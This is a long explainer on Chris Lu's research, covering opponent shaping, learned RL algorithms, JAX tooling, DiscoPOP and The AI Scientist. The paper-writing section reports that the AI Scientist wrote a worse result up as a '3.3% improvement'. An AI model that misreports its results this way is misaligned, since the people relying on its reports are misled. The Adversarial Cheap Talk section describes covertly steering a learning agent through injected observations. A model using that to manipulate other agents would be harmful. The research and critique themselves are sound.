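# Chris Lu: research career from Oxford to automated AI research

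## Education and first research on learning agents, 2019 to 2022

Chris Lu is a machine learning researcher who joined OpenAI in October 2024. He is best known as a joint first author of The AI Scientist, a system that carries a machine learning study from idea to finished paper, and which *Nature* published in March 2026. Before he turned to language models he worked on agents that learn by trial and error, and especially on what happens when one learning agent sets out to influence how another one learns. (Cong Lu, who shares the first authorship of The AI Scientist and was also a doctoral student at Oxford, is a different person.)

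The dates below come from a copy of Lu's home page. The speaker biography for Lu's 2023 talk *Evolutionary Meta-Reinforcement Learning By Simultaneously Training Thousands of Agents* matches the page on Covariant, DeepMind and Oxford.

| When | Where | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2019 | University of California, Berkeley | Student; first paper in 2019 |
| Between Berkeley and Oxford | Covariant, a robotics company | Researcher |
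| From October 2021 | University of Oxford | DPhil (Oxford's PhD) under Jakob Foerster |
| From June 2022 | DeepMind | Research scientist intern |
| From May 2024 | Sakana AI | Research scientist intern |
| From October 2024 | OpenAI | Full-time researcher |

Lu's home page does not give the date of the doctorate. The bibliographic entry *Chris Lu* lists 38 papers between 2019 and 2025, but no thesis.

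### How these agents learn

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, without being shown the right ones. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

Meta-learning uses one learning process to improve another. The inner process might be an agent learning a game over many episodes. The outer process changes something about that run, such as the training rule, and keeps the changes that improve the whole run. An exact gradient for the outer process (the direction of change that most improves the result) is hard to compute because it requires differentiating through thousands of inner updates.

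Evolution strategies get around this. They try many random variations of a solution and move towards those that score best. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives the direction to move in as the average of (ε/σ) · F(x + σε), where x is the solution, F is the score, ε is random noise and σ is the noise size. Each random direction counts in proportion to the score it produced, so F can be anything measurable, including the outcome of an entire training run.

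### Bodies that assemble themselves

Lu's first paper, *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies* (2019), came out of Berkeley and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Lu and Deepak Pathak were joint first authors. Inspired by how single cells once merged into larger organisms, they and their colleagues asked whether robots made of simple, separable parts would cope better with conditions they had never met in training.

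The parts are simulated "limbs", cylinders with a motor at one end. Six of them drop onto the ground at random. At every time step, each limb's network outputs three torques for its motor and two yes-or-no choices: whether to magnetically attach a limb within about 1.33 limb lengths of the motor end, and whether to detach from the limb it hangs on. Joined limbs count as one agent and share one reward. In the standing task, the reward is the height of the body's highest point, so the policy learns to build a body as well as control it, because a stack of limbs can earn far more than separate ones.

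All the limbs use the same network with the same weights. Each limb senses only its own surroundings and receives information about the rest of the body through messages, which are short lists of numbers passed from limb to limb up the structure. Training determines what the messages mean. Because the network controls one limb at a time, it works for a body of any size.

Pathak and colleagues compared this with a single large network controlling all six limbs, which were either free to link up or fixed in a straight chain. On standing, the modular policy scored 17,518, against 4,104 for the single network with free limbs and 5,351 with the chain. On locomotion, which rewards distance, the modular policy scored 8.71, against 0.96 with free limbs and 2.96 with the chain. The modular policy then controlled twelve limbs with no further training and scored 19,796 on standing, better than with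 the six it had trained on. With fewer limbs (the paper gives the number as both three and four), it scored 10,839. A single network retrained from scratch on four limbs scored 7,356.

Some of this advantage comes from better training rather than better generalisation, as Pathak and colleagues concede. In the standing task, the single networks also kept most of their scores when wind was added. The locomotion results are stronger evidence of better generalisation. Over hurdles, the modular policy scored 6.39, while both rivals scored below zero. But over gaps in the ground, it kept only 37% of its training score, while the fixed chain kept 71% of a much lower one.

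### Foerster's lab

Foerster joined Oxford's engineering department in autumn 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* page, so Lu and the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) started there at about the same time. Foerster was already known for his work in multi-agent RL, where several agents learn in the same environment. The publications listed on his site include work on agents that learn to communicate (2016), on the cooperative card game Hanabi (2019), and on zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with a partner it has never trained with. According to a newer University of Oxford profile, the lab now combines large-scale pre-training with RL and search, and also studies the foundations of meta-learning and multi-agent learning.

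Foerster described work on agents with conflicting interests in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Deep RL and the future of AI*. In this work, one agent can act to influence how the others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Lu's first major Oxford paper was about opponent shaping and started from a method Foerster had published in 2017.

### The prisoner's dilemma and LOLA

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects, and both papers use these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

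| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, yet both players get −2 if they both defect and −1 if they both cooperate. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A policy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who use it get −1 each per round.

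Ordinary learning agents mostly fail to find it. A "naive learner" treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its policy to raise its own return. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained two naive learners together. The learners averaged −1.98, which means they defected almost constantly.

A naive learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ²), where θ¹ and θ² are the two players' policy parameters and V¹ is the first player's expected return. An agent using LOLA, the method in that paper, instead improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the opponent has taken one learning step Δθ². That step depends on θ¹ because the opponent learns from playing against the agent. The agent can therefore differentiate through the step to calculate how changing its own policy would alter the opponent's next update. OpenAI's *Learning to model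 other minds* (2017) illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob, where Alice changes her policy so that Bob's next learning step benefits her. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

LOLA needs a model of the opponent's learning because it differentiates through the opponent's update, which requires a formula for that update. Foerster and colleagues built a version that estimates the opponent's parameters from its moves, but it still assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. LOLA also looks only one step ahead, and its second-order derivatives tend to be noisy.

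### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, threw out the formula. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in its own right, a "meta-game" in which a single move is an entire episode of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma it goes like this:

1. Both players play an episode with their current policies.
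2. The opponent updates its policy by whatever learning rule it has.
3. The shaping agent's "meta-policy", a small neural network, takes in both players' last policies and outputs the one its own player will use next.
4. The return from the next episode is the reward for that move.

After 100 moves the run ends and a new opponent starts with a random policy. An optimiser then adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total reward over the run. Lu and colleagues tried two optimisers: Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy, and a genetic algorithm, which varies a population of networks at random and keeps the best.

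Because the total is what counts, the shaper can accept early losses if they leave the opponent easier to exploit later. Nobody has to specify how the opponent learns, because its learning rule is part of how the meta-game moves from one state to the next, just as gravity is part of a walking robot's environment.

Although the method is model-free, in these small games the meta-policy observes the opponent's five probabilities exactly. Only the opponent's learning rule and rewards are hidden. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which Lu co-wrote with Akbir Khan, Timon Willi and others, adds that the original method averaged over a batch of parallel games at each update to get the information it needed, which the 2022 paper had not discussed at length.

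These are the headline scores per round:

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

In the first result, the shaper's payoff was 1.63 higher than the naive learner's. The players' payoffs in a round differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and then by 3, so the shaper must have defected on a cooperating opponent in at least 54% of rounds (with later rounds weighted less). It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and outright defection, and the learner adjusted too slowly to catch up. The learner would have done better to defect constantly instead of learning, since that guarantees at least −2. LOLA, which had a perfect model of the same naive learner, got only −1.30 to the learner's −1.52.

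For each opponent, the main table of M-FOS results reports the better of the two optimisers, and the appendix separates them. Only the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA; the PPO version scored about the same as LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. Against the naive learner, PPO scored −0.51 and the genetic algorithm −0.745, so the two headline numbers came from different versions of M-FOS. The broader claim still holds, because the genetic algorithm alone beat the mutual-cooperation score of −1 against every rival method in the tournament.

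Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a tougher opponent that has advance access to M-FOS's next policy and computes a near-optimal reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner enforces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs that favours itself, so the other player does best by cooperating and accepting the smaller share. As far as the researchers knew, no learning algorithm had discovered this kind of extortion before.

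Two M-FOS agents facing each other ended up playing close to tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues trained each agent against only naive learners at first, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), a follow-up by Kitty Fung, Qizhen Zhang, Lu and others, reports that training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training against other opponent-shaping agents leads to reciprocity. Whether M-FOS agents cooperate therefore depends on their opponent, which complicates the hopeful lesson of LOLA. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), with Lu as second author, describes that lesson as self-interested agents reaching socially optimal outcomes under the right learning rule.

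The same thing happened in a larger test, the Coin Game. Two agents on a 3×3 grid earn a point for any coin they take, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its colour. Here M-FOS had access only to past play, not the opponent's parameters. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. Against an ordinary PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner −24.62. A later survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), describes M-FOS as guiding its partner in this match "toward socially optimal cooperation", which is too favourable. The partner learned to pick up more coins of its own colour, but M-FOS took most of the benefit, and the pair's combined score was less than half that of two M-FOS agents.

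### Adversarial Cheap Talk

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, presented at the ICML conference in 2023, Lu and colleagues studied how an outside agent could influence a learner only by adding irrelevant numbers to what it observes. The agent could not hide real information or change the task or the rewards. They proved that these messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate entry for every situation, provided it starts out treating all the messages alike. The messages can affect neural networks, because what a network learns in one situation changes how it behaves in others. In simple control tasks, they could slow or speed up a learner's training, and could also instil habits during training that let the agent steer the learner afterwards. Lu and colleagues found the messages with evolution strategies, scoring each candidate by a learner's complete training run. For the simplest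 task, balancing a pole on a cart, they trained 8,388,608 learners from scratch, 8,192 at a time, in about two hours on a single graphics processor.

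## Doctoral research on discovering algorithms, 2022 to 2024

People designed nearly all the widely used RL algorithms by hand, using mathematics, intuition and experiment. Lu spent much of his doctorate investigating whether a search could find better ones. He used evolution strategies, as in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, but here each candidate was a training rule.

The main result is an algorithm that Lu, Jakub Grudzien Kuba and colleagues presented in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* at NeurIPS 2022. Lu and Kuba were joint first authors. The team started from PPO, the standard algorithm that had also trained some of the M-FOS agents.

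### The part of PPO that people chose

PPO collects experience with the current policy and then improves the policy using two numbers for each action taken. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. The ratio, r, is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Raising r·A makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but big changes are risky because the estimates of A are noisy. PPO therefore maximises the average of

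min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" holds r within a small distance ε of 1. Once a good action's ratio passes 1+ε, the objective stops rising and PPO has no reason to push further.

Earlier in 2022, Kuba, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Foerster had published a framework called mirror learning, which treats PPO as one member of an infinite family. Every member maximises r·A minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy, called the drift function. PPO's drift is ReLU((r − clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε))·A), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Other functions qualify if they are never negative, equal zero when the policy has not changed, and have zero slope at that point. Any algorithm that meets these conditions provably improves with every update and converges to the best possible return. (The proof assumes that each update finds the exact maximum. In practice, algorithms take a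 few gradient steps on sampled data.)

So the theory leaves the drift function free, and PPO's version is just one that people happened to choose.

### Searching for a better penalty

Lu and colleagues replaced the drift function with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its inputs are combinations of 1−r, log r and A that all equal zero when r is 1, and it has no constant terms, so an unchanged policy always gets a penalty of zero. A slightly shifted ReLU at the output satisfies the other two conditions. They also added PPO's drift before the ReLU, so the search began close to PPO. If PPO's penalty had been the best available, the network could have learned to add nothing.

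Lu and colleagues searched with evolution strategies, trying 32 variations of the network in each round. They used each variation to train an agent from scratch for 30 million steps on Ant, a four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator, and scored the variation by the return of the agent's final policy.

After 672 rounds, or about 21,500 complete training runs, they had an algorithm they called Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). The search took two days on one machine with four V100 graphics processors (GPUs), about 32 seconds of GPU time per agent.

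They also ran the search without starting from PPO. This search ran for two days on 350 workers, each with its own AI chip, and trained on several robots. It rediscovered something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and the result did much worse than LPO. More training might have narrowed the gap, since performance was still rising, but the successful search had started from a human design and improved it.

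### From network to formula

To see what LPO had learned, Lu and colleagues plotted how strongly its objective pushes r up or down for each combination of r and A. When a bad action has already become much less likely, PPO stops lowering its probability, but LPO raises it again, which they call rollback. For good actions, LPO keeps raising the probability past PPO's limit but eases off gradually, and the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors, eventually have no effect. Both features keep the policy more random, so the agent explores more. The plots also showed spikes near r = 1, but Lu and colleagues left them out of the formula because adding them did not help.

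They then wrote a drift function by hand to reproduce the two main features. This is Discovered Policy Optimisation:

- If A ≥ 0: f = ReLU((r − 1)A − α·tanh((r − 1)A/α)), with α = 2
- If A < 0: f = ReLU(log(r)·A − β·tanh(log(r)·A/β)), with β = 0.6

Here f is the penalty, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β set how quickly the penalty grows. The function tanh levels off at 1 or −1 but almost equals its input near zero, so the penalty for small policy changes is almost zero.

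Take a bad action with A = −1 whose probability has halved, so r = 0.5. Then log(0.5) × −1 = 0.693, and 0.6 × tanh(0.693/0.6) = 0.492, so the penalty is 0.693 − 0.492 = 0.201. PPO's penalty, taking ε = 0.2, is (0.5 − 0.8) × −1 = 0.3. PPO's is larger, but training follows the slope of r·A − f. For PPO that slope is zero here, and for Discovered Policy Optimisation it is +0.34, so the optimiser raises r again. The same calculation for other cases gives:

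| Action | r | Push on r, PPO | Push on r, Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (A = 1) | 1.1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Good (A = 1) | 1.5 | 0 | +0.94 |
| Good (A = 1) | 5 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

Lu and colleagues compared the algorithms on a range of Brax robots, with ten runs each. They kept the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO, and gave PPO an extra normalisation step that improved it. LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation beat PPO in most of these environments, even though the search had used only Ant. The two-line formula did as well as the network. They also tested all three on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, again with settings tuned for PPO. They published learning curves rather than a table of scores, so the improvement is hard to summarise in a single number. They warned that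 the search may have exploited quirks of Brax's version of PPO, which its developers optimised for speed rather than for learning from little data.

### Rules that know how much time is left

LPO cannot adjust to how much training time remains, because its penalty depends only on r and A. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the network another input, n/N, where n is the number of steps taken so far and N is the total the agent will get. Matthew Jackson and Lu were joint first authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR.

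This time the search trained agents on MinAtar's Space Invaders. Early in training, the rule it found resembles LPO. It raises the probability of good actions without a limit, rolls back decreases in the probability of bad ones, and encourages randomness. By the end of training, it rolls back increases for good actions, lets the probability of bad ones keep falling, and discourages randomness. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a shift from optimism to pessimism. The new rule significantly outperformed both LPO and PPO across MinAtar and Brax, though with only three runs per environment. It often overtook PPO only near the end of training, which suggests that PPO had settled on a policy too early.

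They also gave timing information to Learned Policy Gradient, an earlier DeepMind method in which a network produces the training targets for the agent. On one grid-world task, the time-aware version reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps. Adding a hand-designed learning-rate schedule to the original method made no significant difference, so slowing the learning over time does not explain the gain on its own.

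DeepMind had trained Learned Policy Gradient by differentiating through the agent's updates, but memory limits how many updates this can cover. The method therefore evaluates each rule over a short stretch of training, and gives little credit to one that sacrifices early performance for a better final result. When Jackson and colleagues trained the time-aware version this way, it scored lower and did not adapt to the length of training. Evolution strategies avoid the problem because they need only the final score.

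Jackson and Lu discussed the paper in a June 2024 episode of The AutoML Podcast. According to the episode description, they covered how flexible a learned algorithm can be while still performing well, where to get data that helps it generalise, and how to make it easy to use.

Researchers have since searched larger spaces of algorithms. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on DiscoRL, a method that learns the update rule from the experience of many agents. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with earlier work that tuned a few settings or learned a single objective, as LPO did. LPO remains a reference point in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). That paper won an outstanding paper award at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, according to a news page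 by its co-author Wang. Lu's next step was DiscoPOP, in which a language model proposes the variations.

### PureJaxRL and the cost of search

A search that needs 21,500 training runs is practical only if each run is very fast. RL training was usually slow because the environment ran on the CPU while the neural network ran on a GPU. At every step, the program had to copy observations to the GPU, wait for the network to choose actions, and copy them back. *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale*, a set of lecture slides by Foerster, gives the example of the card game Hanabi, where 100 million steps of training took about seven days on a V100, or 165 steps per second. Collecting experience on many CPUs at once helps, but some of the data is out of date by the time the network learns from it.

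Lu therefore wrote the environment, the policy and the training rule in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and similar chips. Together they form one program that stays on the GPU. JAX can also turn a function that handles one input into one that handles thousands in parallel. Researchers can use this to run thousands of copies of a game, or apply it to the whole training program to train thousands of agents at once, each with its own random seed, settings or candidate drift function.

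Lu released this approach as PureJaxRL in April 2023, after using its precursors for M-FOS, Discovered Policy Optimisation and *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *PureJaxRL (End-to-End RL Training in Pure Jax)*, reports that a single agent trained ten times faster than with CleanRL, a popular set of implementations in the PyTorch library. On one GPU of an unspecified model, 2,048 PPO agents trained in half the time PyTorch needed for one. The headline speed-up of over 4,000 times (2,048 × 2 = 4,096) therefore applies to total throughput, not to the time needed to train one agent.

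In the abstract for a January 2024 talk, Lu argued that this would let academic labs run experiments with trillions of frames and narrow the gap with industry. His case is strong for algorithm search, because evolution strategies can use as many parallel agents as the hardware allows.

In *JaxMARL* (2023), Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, with Lu among the lead authors, applied the approach to multi-agent RL. They rewrote a range of common environments in JAX and built SMAX, an approximate version of a popular StarCraft benchmark that runs without the game. Training was about 14 times faster for a single run, and up to 12,500 times faster with many runs in parallel. In one test, 1,024 runs finished in 198 seconds, while one run with the older PyMARL library took 70 minutes. Nearly all of the speedup comes from parallelism, because a single copy of most of their JAX environments ran slower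 than the original. Rutherford and colleagues hoped that faster runs would also improve testing, because half of the 75 recent papers in one review had used only one environment.

However, somebody has to rewrite each environment in JAX, and researchers may drift towards problems that are easy to rewrite. Foerster has lectured on the failure modes of relying on GPU environments. Rewriting has since become much cheaper. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used coding agents to translate slow environments into fast JAX or Rust versions for under $10.

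### Faster memory, from the DeepMind internship

Lu interned on DeepMind's Discovery Team. The work for the NeurIPS paper *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) came from that internship, according to a footnote in the paper. The paper is about agents that adapt to a new task through memory alone, without changing their weights, which can require them to remember thousands of steps.

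Recurrent networks, the usual choice, process a sequence one step at a time during training. Transformers can train on all the steps in parallel, but become slow to run as the history grows. A state space model updates its memory with a linear rule, xₙ = A·xₙ₋₁ + B·uₙ, where x is the memory, u is the new input, and A and B are learned matrices. Because the rule is linear, a computer can combine the steps in any grouping and get the same answer, so training can run in parallel, and each new step needs little computation even as the history grows.

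In RL, a batch of data often contains the end of one episode and the start of another, and the agent has to clear its memory in between. Lu and colleagues attached an end-of-episode flag to each step and changed the combining operation so that it discards everything before the flag. They proved that the steps could still be combined in any grouping.

On a suite of memory tasks, the modified model outperformed a standard recurrent network and ran over six times faster. In another test, agents had to balance a pole with randomly scrambled observations and controls. They trained with 16 attempts per episode. When given 32, the modified model still performed well, while the recurrent network seemed to have overfitted to the shorter length. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) later used the same type of resettable model to predict an environment's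 behavior, so that an agent can train on the predictions.

### Open-ended worlds

Every search described so far had a fixed score to maximise. Lu also worked on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting results without a fixed goal. Biological evolution is the standard example.

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a small world in which neural-network agents need energy to survive. The agents can eat, move, send messages, change the land and reproduce. Each child gets a slightly altered copy of its parent's network. Agents have no reward to maximise, but those that eat and reproduce more pass on more copies. The world also contains robots that agents can program by sending them messages. Lu and colleagues showed how to arrange these robots to run a simple system already known to be capable of any computation, which proved that the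 robots could also carry out any computation in an unlimited world.

They designed that arrangement by hand, and the one that evolved was far simpler. In a run of 65,536 steps on one A100 GPU, with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed a diagonal bridge of food-producing land and travelled along it, while the robots helped make it fertile. Energy use spiked, then fell when the bridge collapsed. Over time the agents' actions also became more sensitive to messages. Lu and colleagues count this as rudimentary communication, although sensitivity alone does not show that the messages carried useful information. The world allowed complex technology, but the agents did not keep building on what they had made.

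*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), by Jonathan Cook and Lu as joint first authors with three colleagues, is about how agents can accumulate knowledge and skills over generations. Each generation could learn from the previous one as well as on its own. In one version, agents passed on knowledge through what they remembered within an episode, and in the other they passed on skills through training, which changed their weights. Improvements built up over generations when the training balanced imitation with independent learning.

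*Kinetix* (2024), led by Michael Matthews and Michael Beukman with Lu as a co-author, applied the idea to physics. It trains agents on an open-ended range of physical control tasks. In his slides, Foerster presents it as a step towards a general-purpose decision-making model that researchers could use on new tasks, either directly or after some further training. The paper was given an oral presentation at ICLR in 2025. By then, Lu had left Oxford for OpenAI.

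## Sakana AI in 2024: language models that write algorithms and papers

In May 2024 Lu began an internship at Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up. By August he had co-written two papers there in which language models do more of the research. In DiscoPOP, a language model writes the candidate algorithms. In The AI Scientist, it also plans and runs the experiments and writes the paper.

According to Metacast's episode page for a joint interview, *Sakana AI* (2025), Lu had already worked with Robert Lange, a founding member of Sakana who specialises in evolutionary algorithms. Their earlier papers used meta-learning to discover better evolutionary algorithms. David Ha guided the AI Scientist project for Sakana. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune joined it from the University of British Columbia, where they worked on open-ended search. In 2019 Clune had proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automate the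 making of AI. He and Cong Lu had recently used language models to judge which discoveries were interesting enough to explore further. Foerster advised on both papers.

### DiscoPOP

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it to give answers that people prefer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does the fine-tuning with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point:

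ρ = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and π_ref is the frozen copy. At the start ρ is zero, and it grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. Training then reduces a loss:

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

The constant β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. Other methods put a different function of βρ in the same place, so people had again filled a free slot by hand, as they had with PPO's drift function. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill it instead. Lu shared the first authorship with Samuel Holt and Claudio Fanconi of Cambridge. Their search is a loop:

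1. The prompt gives GPT-4 several known losses as code, with their scores.
2. GPT-4 writes down a line of reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss.
3. Automatic tests check the code. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
4. The program fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model with the new loss and leaves every other setting alone.
5. The fine-tuned model answers the questions in MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.
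6. The score goes into the prompt for the next round.

This search took about 100 training runs, compared with about 21,500 for Learnt Policy Optimisation, probably because GPT-4 had already learned a lot about loss functions and did not have to start from random variations. In a warm-up test on image classification, GPT-4 tried and tuned one known technique, tried a second, and then combined the two for a further gain.

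The loss that the team named DiscoPOP blends two others:

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − s)·log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s·exp(−βρ), where s = σ(βρ/0.05)

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When the model leans towards the rejected answer, s is close to 0 and the formula is almost the same as DPO. As the model shifts towards the preferred answer, s gets close to 1 and the exponential term dominates, which continues to train the model harder on pairs it already ranks correctly.

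The exponential curve lies above the DPO curve (at ρ = 0 their values are 1 and 0.69), and DiscoPOP switches from the DPO curve to the exponential one in a narrow band around zero, so its loss has to rise there. As βρ increases, the loss falls to 0.79 at βρ ≈ −0.12, rises to 0.88 at βρ ≈ 0.07, and then keeps falling. A convex function never rises and then falls, so DiscoPOP is not convex, unlike the standard losses.

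Every pair starts at ρ = 0, on the rising stretch of the loss, so the first training step pushes the model towards the *rejected* answer. (The paper describes the gradient there as negative, but its formula gives a slope of about +0.78.) Lu and colleagues suggest that the shape might help by adding randomness or by acting as a curriculum, an order in which the model learns from the examples, but they did not test either explanation.

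On MT-Bench, DiscoPOP scored 7.92 and DPO 7.89. Five other discovered losses scored higher, but the team picked DiscoPOP partly for its results on tasks outside the search. The table gives win rates on two of these tasks. AlpacaEval compares single answers, and the summarisation test uses Reddit posts. "Length-adjusted" rates correct for the grader's preference for long answers.

| Test | DPO | DiscoPOP | Best other discovered loss |
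|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| Same, length-adjusted | 12.8% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| AlpacaEval, against the starting model, length-adjusted | 63.3% | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| Summaries, against human-preferred ones | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Same, length-adjusted | 82.8% | 81.9% | 78.7% |

DiscoPOP did better than the team's own DPO model in conversation but not in most of the summarisation comparisons. Even the lead in conversation is uncertain, because a DPO model released by the company Hugging Face and trained by the same recipe scored 14.7% on the second row. The held-out tasks are also not a fully independent check, because the team used them to help decide which loss to call DiscoPOP. Sakana AI overstated the results when it announced that DiscoPOP outperforms DPO across multiple held-out tasks.

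On a third task, writing positive film reviews, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO for moderate values of β while staying closer to the starting model, but it failed at low and high values. At β = 0.01 it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it had settled in the dip to the left of zero. At 2.5 and above, training collapsed. The search had used only β = 0.05.

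*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) later used less compute by searching for a loss function on simulated robot tasks and then transferring it to language models. Sakana has since presented DiscoPOP in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* as an early milestone in its work on self-improving AI.

### From an idea to a paper

DiscoPOP changed one function to raise a score, while The AI Scientist, which Sakana released in August 2024, chooses its own question within a field. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the template-based version and examine in detail one paper it generated.

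People first supply the template: a small training program that runs in minutes, a plotting script, and a blank conference paper. For the case study, the program trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps. The data were sets of points on a plane, including one shaped like a dinosaur.

The system then builds an archive of ideas, starting with one or two that people provide. In each round, a language model reads the archive and proposes a new idea, with a plan for the experiments and its own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. It can search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, up to ten times, and drops the idea if it finds a paper that is too similar. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the case-study idea in the sixth round. The idea was to split the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for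 fine detail, and let the network learn how much weight to give each at every stage of noise removal. Claude rated it 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty.

The system relies on Aider for its experiments, an open-source coding assistant that uses a language model to edit existing programs. Aider plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If one crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and can try up to four times to fix the problem. After each experiment, it writes notes, as in a laboratory journal, and revises the plan. In the case study, it built the two branches, got weak results, and improved the network that weighted the branches. The final model's error fell from 0.989 to 0.862 on the dinosaur but rose from 0.090 to 0.093 on another shape, a pair of crescents.

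Aider then fills in the blank paper section by section, with instructions to use only results from the experiments. The system searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds, revises the draft to cut repetition, and sends any typesetting errors back to Aider. This produced an 11-page paper with nine references. The numbers in its main table matched the logs, but in the text, the worse result on the crescents appeared as a "3.3% improvement" and the GPU type was wrong. The Automated Reviewer, which scores papers under conference guidelines, gave it 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

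Lu and colleagues found a subtler mistake in the code. The detail branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but it used only the first two of the enlarged values, so the enlargement had no real effect. The method still improved the results, though probably not for the reason given in the paper. Lu and colleagues thought the branches were acting as a "mixture of experts", in which parts of a network specialise. They judged the system to be at about the level of a novice researcher who can carry out an idea well but may not understand why it worked.

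### 616 ideas, 290 papers

Lu and colleagues ran the system in three areas of machine learning: diffusion models, small language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after fitting its training data. They compared four language models in each area, and each run of about 50 ideas took around 12 hours on eight GPUs. These are the totals over the three areas. Cost per paper is the cost of all of a model's runs divided by the number of papers it finished.

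| Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Finished papers | Average score by area | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 3.4 to 4.1 | $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 45 | 2.9 to 3.7 | $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 90 | 3.1 to 3.3 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 2.0 to 2.3 | $5 |

The team put the cost at about $15 a paper, nearly all of it for calls to language models. GPT-4o cost more per paper because its LaTeX, the typesetting code for papers, often did not compile. Each model judged the novelty of its own ideas, so the third column is weak evidence of originality.

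The Automated Reviewer assigned the scores, on a scale where papers accepted at NeurIPS average about 6. Lu and colleagues write in the abstract that the system can produce papers that exceed a top conference's acceptance threshold. The highest score in their results is exactly 6, which only Claude's diffusion run reached.

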